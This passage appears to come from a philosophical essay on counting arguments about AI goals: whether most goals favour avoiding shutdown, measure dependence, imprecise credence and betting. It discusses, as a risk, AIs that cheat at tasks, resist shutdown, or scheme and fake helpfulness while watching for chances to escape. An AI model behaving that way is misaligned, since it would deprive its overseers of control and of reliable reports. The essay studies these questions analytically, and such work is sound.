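Still, cheating may be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that we should expect such a model to behave worse when the stakes are higher. MacDiarmid and colleagues give this view some support, since their model went on from cheating at coding to more serious misbehaviour. But this mostly didn't happen when they had told the model that cheating was acceptable. So two models that cheat equally often could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how they learned to cheat.

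## If no description is privileged, are claims about most goals empty?

We can't learn what goals a future AI will have by testing finished models. People who want to forecast its behaviour anyway may return to the claim that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That claim needs a measure over possible goals, and we haven't found a privileged one, so the claim might seem empty.

Claims about most goals can still be meaningful if no description is privileged. Such a claim can be true on one measure and false on another, or true on all of them. Speed also depends on the standpoint from which it is measured. A train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to its passengers, and both figures are correct. Other facts, such as whether the train hits the buffers at the end of the line, are the same from every standpoint.

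### Four verdicts

| Verdict on "most goals favour X" | When it applies | What we can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | Nobody has said how to weigh goals, and the context doesn't supply a way | Nothing |
| True relative to a stated measure | Someone has chosen a measure, and it gives these goals more than half the weight | How an agent will probably behave if its goal comes from that measure |
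| Indeterminate within a range | We accept several measures, and they disagree about whether the share is above half | Only what all the measures agree on, such as a minimum share |
| True on every reasonable measure | All the measures we accept put the share above half | That an agent will probably do X, if one of these measures matches how it gets its goal |

When there are four outcomes with i.i.d. utilities, staying on is best for 3/4 of goals. This is a theorem about one measure over goals. A programmer who set an AI's utilities with a random number generator could use the theorem to predict what the AI would do. To apply it to a language model, we would need a reason to think that training resembles the random number generator.

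When we divided the outcomes in other ways, the share ranged from 1/4 to about 7/8. If we accept all those divisions, it is indeterminate whether most goals favour staying on, but we can still make the weaker claim that at least a fifth do. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to take precautions.

However, nothing fixes the ends of this range, so if we accept every division of the outcomes, the share of goals that favour staying on could be almost anything. Suppose the AI can choose among *a* outcomes of staying on and *b* outcomes of shutting down, all with i.i.d. utilities. The share is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). It is about 3 per cent with three ways of staying on and 100 shutdown messages, and about 99 per cent with 100 ways of staying on and one of shutting down.

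Some comparisons hold even if no description is privileged. If we give the AI one more thing it could do while running, and change nothing else, the share of goals that favour staying on can't fall, because the AI can ignore the new option. Like Tarsney's dominance results, this holds on every measure. But to say that *most* goals favour staying on, we first have to decide which measures are reasonable.

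### A counting argument about counting arguments

*Counting arguments in AI safety* is the May 2026 post about Bertrand's chords, and its writer gave this name to a commenter's claim that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals on almost any measure. The commenter later defended the claim by saying that there is a fact about how AIs get their goals, even if we don't know it, and that we would have to put very specific information into the distribution to make friendly goals common.

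There may well be such a fact, just as there is a fact about how someone drew a particular chord. But "almost any measure" has no definite meaning without a way to weigh the measures.

For example, we could divide goals into two kinds, friendly and unfriendly. A measure gives friendly goals some share of the weight, between 0 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over these shares, 99 per cent of measures give friendly goals a share of more than 1 per cent.

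Now suppose we divide goals into 1,000 kinds, of which one is friendly, and spread probability evenly over all the ways of sharing weight among them. The chance that friendly goals get more than 1 per cent of the weight is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000, so the commenter seems to be right. But if we draw the divisions so that 500 of the 1,000 kinds are friendly, nearly every measure gives friendly goals about half the weight.

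Weighing measures therefore brings back the problem of how to divide up goals. It also adds nothing to choosing a single measure, because the weighted average of the measures is itself a single measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains for probability distributions in general. In the example with one friendly kind out of 1,000, the average gives friendly goals a share of 1/1,000, the same as applying the principle of indifference directly to the 1,000 kinds.

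The commenter could avoid this regress by saying that friendly goals have a tiny share on *every* reasonable measure. We then don't need to weigh the measures, but we still need to know which ones are reasonable.

### Which measures are reasonable?

A definition of "reasonable" is circular if deciding whether a measure is reasonable requires checking what share it gives to friendly goals. The commenter's remark about specific information might be circular in this way. If "specific information" means whatever makes friendly goals likely, then friendly goals are rare on every reasonable measure by definition.

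We could instead call a measure reasonable if it takes few words to describe. This isn't circular, but the number of words depends on the language, as we saw when the word "clipoff" made a complicated goal look simple.

The commenter also asked whether the writer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence would spend its time building anime cat-girls. The writer said no, because deep ignorance doesn't justify that figure, and what we know about the economy and AI companies suggests that they would select against such an AI. The commenter preferred to imagine an agent whose goal is a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely, and offered to bet at 999,999 to 1 that it wouldn't want cat-girls.

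This is a safe bet in ordinary languages. A single description of 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text, has a weight of about one in a million. But the same bet is safe against almost any particular goal, including most unfriendly ones. To compare friendly goals with unfriendly ones, we have to compare the total weights of two large classes. If every friendly goal needs a long description, friendly goals have little weight in total. But how long the description must be depends on which concepts the language already contains.

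A third option is to accept only measures that match some method by which developers might train an AI. We can often tell whether developers might use a method without knowing what goals it would produce, so this definition needn't be circular. But a claim about most goals is then a claim about training, so we need evidence about training to support it.

Some evidence already counts against the most sweeping version of the claim. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post for AI Optimists, one participant said that unwanted ways of generalising have most of the weight on any reasonable measure. Another asked why this didn't rule out image classification, speech synthesis and AI assistants. Assistants trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in many other languages. A measure that makes such successes almost impossible describes training poorly, though they are weaker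 evidence about the goals of an AI that was only pretending to be helpful.

The commenter on the May 2026 post used invented figures to illustrate how much depends on training. A superintelligent network with random parameters might have a 1 in 10^(9,999) chance of being friendly. After training on a large body of data, the chance might be about 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to about 50 per cent. The commenter concluded that counting is somewhat informative, but that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the distribution. If so, we could learn very little about the AIs that developers actually build from a claim about random networks, even one that held on every reasonable measure.

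The commenter also compared counting arguments to a growing mole, which is worrying even before a doctor has tested it. But doctors know roughly how often growing moles turn out to be cancerous, and we have no such record for superintelligent AIs.

### Using several measures at once

We can reason with probabilities without choosing a single measure. Many philosophers think that when evidence is scarce, we should represent someone's opinion by a set of probability distributions, an approach called imprecise credence. The set is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and revise it in the usual way when new evidence arrives. The committee has a definite view only when all its members agree.

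Suppose we have seen one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and we know nothing about a second coin. A single distribution would probably give heads a probability of about 1/2 for both coins. A committee can represent the difference in what we know, because its members all say about 1/2 for the first coin, while their answers for the second range from 0 to 1.

The philosopher Jake Chandler used a version of Bertrand's paradox to argue for committees. If we suspend judgement about a quantity, we should treat equal intervals of it alike. We should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the time ice spends in a cloud and the speed at which it falls, which are inversely proportional, like specific volume and density. No single distribution can meet both conditions, but a committee that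 includes every distribution can. Its members' probabilities for any interval, on either scale, range from 0 to 1. Unlike Norton's way of representing ignorance, a committee lets us keep using probabilities.

In the shutdown example, we could have one member for each way of dividing the outcomes. If the members treat the shares of goals as probabilities, their probabilities that the AI will stay on are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. If we also include every weighted average of these opinions, as the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended, we get the whole range from 1/4 to 7/8.

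The range alone leaves out some of what the members have in common. Each member's probabilities for staying on and shutting down add up to 1, so none of them makes both likely. All of them also make the AI at least as likely to stay on if it has more to do while running, but not all of them make it likely to stay on.

### How the members learn

Suppose developers repeat a training procedure 1,000 times, and 30 of the resulting AIs resist shutdown in a test. The members should now agree on a figure close to 3 per cent. Whether they do depends on how stubborn they are. Suppose a member began with a probability of *m* that an AI from this procedure would resist, and held this opinion as firmly as if it were based on *w* earlier training runs. The member's new probability is

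(*w* × *m* + 30) / (*w* + 1,000).

| Starting probability | Stubbornness (*w*) | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 7/8 | 8 | 3.7% |
| 7/8 | 100,000 | 86.7% |

However many times the developers repeat the procedure, a committee member could be stubborn enough to stay close to 7/8. If the committee has members with every possible degree of stubbornness, its range of opinion hardly narrows. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

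James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credence, accepts belief inertia for a coin we know nothing about. He argues that if we really know nothing about the coin, we also don't know what to learn from its tosses. But Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is much more general. If the committee must include every distribution that fits our evidence, its opinions on any claim will range from 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically settles the claim. Vallinder's example is a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten an extremely hot curry with him a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that the friend will have this curry tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high, but the committee would include members who hold each of these opinions.

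Vallinder also proves that excluding members with extreme starting opinions isn't enough to solve the problem. If all the members start between 1/4 and 7/8, then for any evidence and any point in that range, some possible member will still end up at that point. We also have to exclude members who are too stubborn, and the evidence doesn't determine where to draw that line.

Anyone who wants a claim about goals to hold on every reasonable measure has the same problem. If they accept every measure that fits the evidence, almost no claim about most goals will hold on all of them. If they exclude some, they have to make a judgement that goes beyond the evidence. But this judgement needn't be circular. It seems sensible to exclude members who would hardly change their minds after 1,000 training runs, and this rule removes stubborn optimists as well as pessimists.

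One reader of the May 2026 post complained that its reasoning would count against using probability in any new situation. That would be true if we had to accept every measure. The writer replied that the post claims only that counting is not a good way to choose starting probabilities and can make us overconfident.

New evidence can also make the members disagree more. Suppose an AI looks at the result of a fair coin toss and reports "heads". The AI is either honest and always reports the truth, or dishonest and always reports the opposite. Before the report, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, each member's probability for heads equals their probability that the AI is honest. If those range from 1/4 to 7/8, so do their opinions about the coin. This effect is called dilation, and the philosopher Roger White thinks that such examples count against imprecise credence.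 But the members have done nothing unreasonable, since they disagree about how far to trust the AI. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that under a much wider class of theories, evidence can make people less opinionated, so dilation isn't a defect unique to committees.

### Bets and decisions

Some people think we always have a precise probability, whether or not we admit it, because we have to act. The commenter on the May 2026 post imagined people in a separate reality who will learn how superintelligence turned out here but won't be affected by it. They are offered a bet that pays them a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs them one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, and the commenter argued that anyone who accepts has an implied probability distribution.

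But accepting this bet shows only that they give survival a probability of more than about 1 in 100 billion. To find a precise probability, we would need a single price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet, and there may not be one. The committee in the shutdown example would unanimously pay anything below 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the AI stays on, and would unanimously sell the ticket for anything above 87.5 cents. Between these prices the members disagree. The post's writer similarly described being unwilling to bet at close to even odds but more willing as the odds become more extreme.

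Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief must be probabilities, since otherwise we would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money. *10 Not Bayes* objects that the premises of any such proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so they already assume that degrees of belief have to be probabilities. This is true of every valid proof, and it doesn't make the premises false. But the betting argument also assumes that we would buy or sell a given bet at the same price, which defenders of imprecise credence deny.

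Adam Elga raised a different problem in 2010. Suppose somebody offers us two bets, one after the other. On the first, we lose $10 if the AI stays on and win $15 if it shuts down. On the second, we win $15 if it stays on and lose $10 if it shuts down. For a committee member who gives staying on a probability of 7/8, the first bet has an expected value of about −$6.88. For a member who gives it 1/4, the second has an expected value of −$3.75. The committee therefore doesn't unanimously favour either bet, so we might refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee us a gain of $5.

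Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga hadn't established this, and Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets. If we know in advance that both bets are coming, we can also compare complete plans. By every member's probabilities, accepting both is worth $5 more than refusing both. The case is harder if we don't know about the second bet when we refuse the first.

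We can sometimes make important decisions without a precise probability. Suppose developers will gain some amount if they deploy an AI that accepts shutdown, and lose nine times as much if they deploy one that resists. They should deploy only if the probability of resistance is below 1/10. If the committee's estimates of that probability range from 1/4 to 7/8, every member opposes deployment. If the loss is instead only a ninth of the gain, the threshold is 9/10 and every member favours deployment. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 1/2 and the members disagree. The developers then need another rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. If the committee also included a member who divided shutdown into 100 messages, and so put the probability of resistance at 3 per cent, it would no longer be unanimous in the first case.

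### Optimists have the same problem

The paradoxes also undermine arguments that AIs will probably have benign goals. When shutdown is a single outcome, three quarters of goals favour staying on. If the AI can instead choose among nine shutdown messages, three quarters favour shutting down, and an optimist could quote that figure as easily as a pessimist could quote the first.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence is for and against one. Suppose we have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. We are sure of only one star, so Lohn assigns a Belief of 1/6 to rolling a star. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The two figures differ because we haven't seen the other three sides.

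Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptical experts gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and concerned experts gave it 0.25. In Lohn's framework, both groups could have a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005. The sceptics might have strong evidence against catastrophe, which would lower its Plausibility to about 0.5, while the concerned group might have almost none, leaving the Plausibility close to 1. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' reasons suggest that their Beliefs differ too.

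Lohn expects that people's ignorance about AI may produce high Plausibility figures that motivate stronger policy. But if we have no evidence at all about what an AI wants, "it will resist shutdown" and "it will accept shutdown" both have a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. To justify precautions, we also have to consider how much worse one mistake would be than the other. With partial evidence, the fractions in the die example depend on treating the six sides as equally likely, and an AI's possible goals aren't already divided into units that we could count in the same way.

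*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that it offers no positive argument that AI will be easy to align. Its writer became more optimistic after rejecting several arguments for danger, which can be reasonable. If a bad argument raised our probability of catastrophe from 10 to 50 per cent, we should go back to 10 per cent when we find the mistake. But we still need a reason for the 10 per cent, and if it came from spreading probability evenly over some list of outcomes, it has the same problem.

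Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming at 0.1 per cent or less, partly because of how networks learn. In their post for AI Optimists, they argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

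These are better reasons than counting, because they concern how developers train AIs. But they don't justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Language models can now work through long chains of reasoning by writing out each step, and adding the word "not" to an instruction can completely change what they do.
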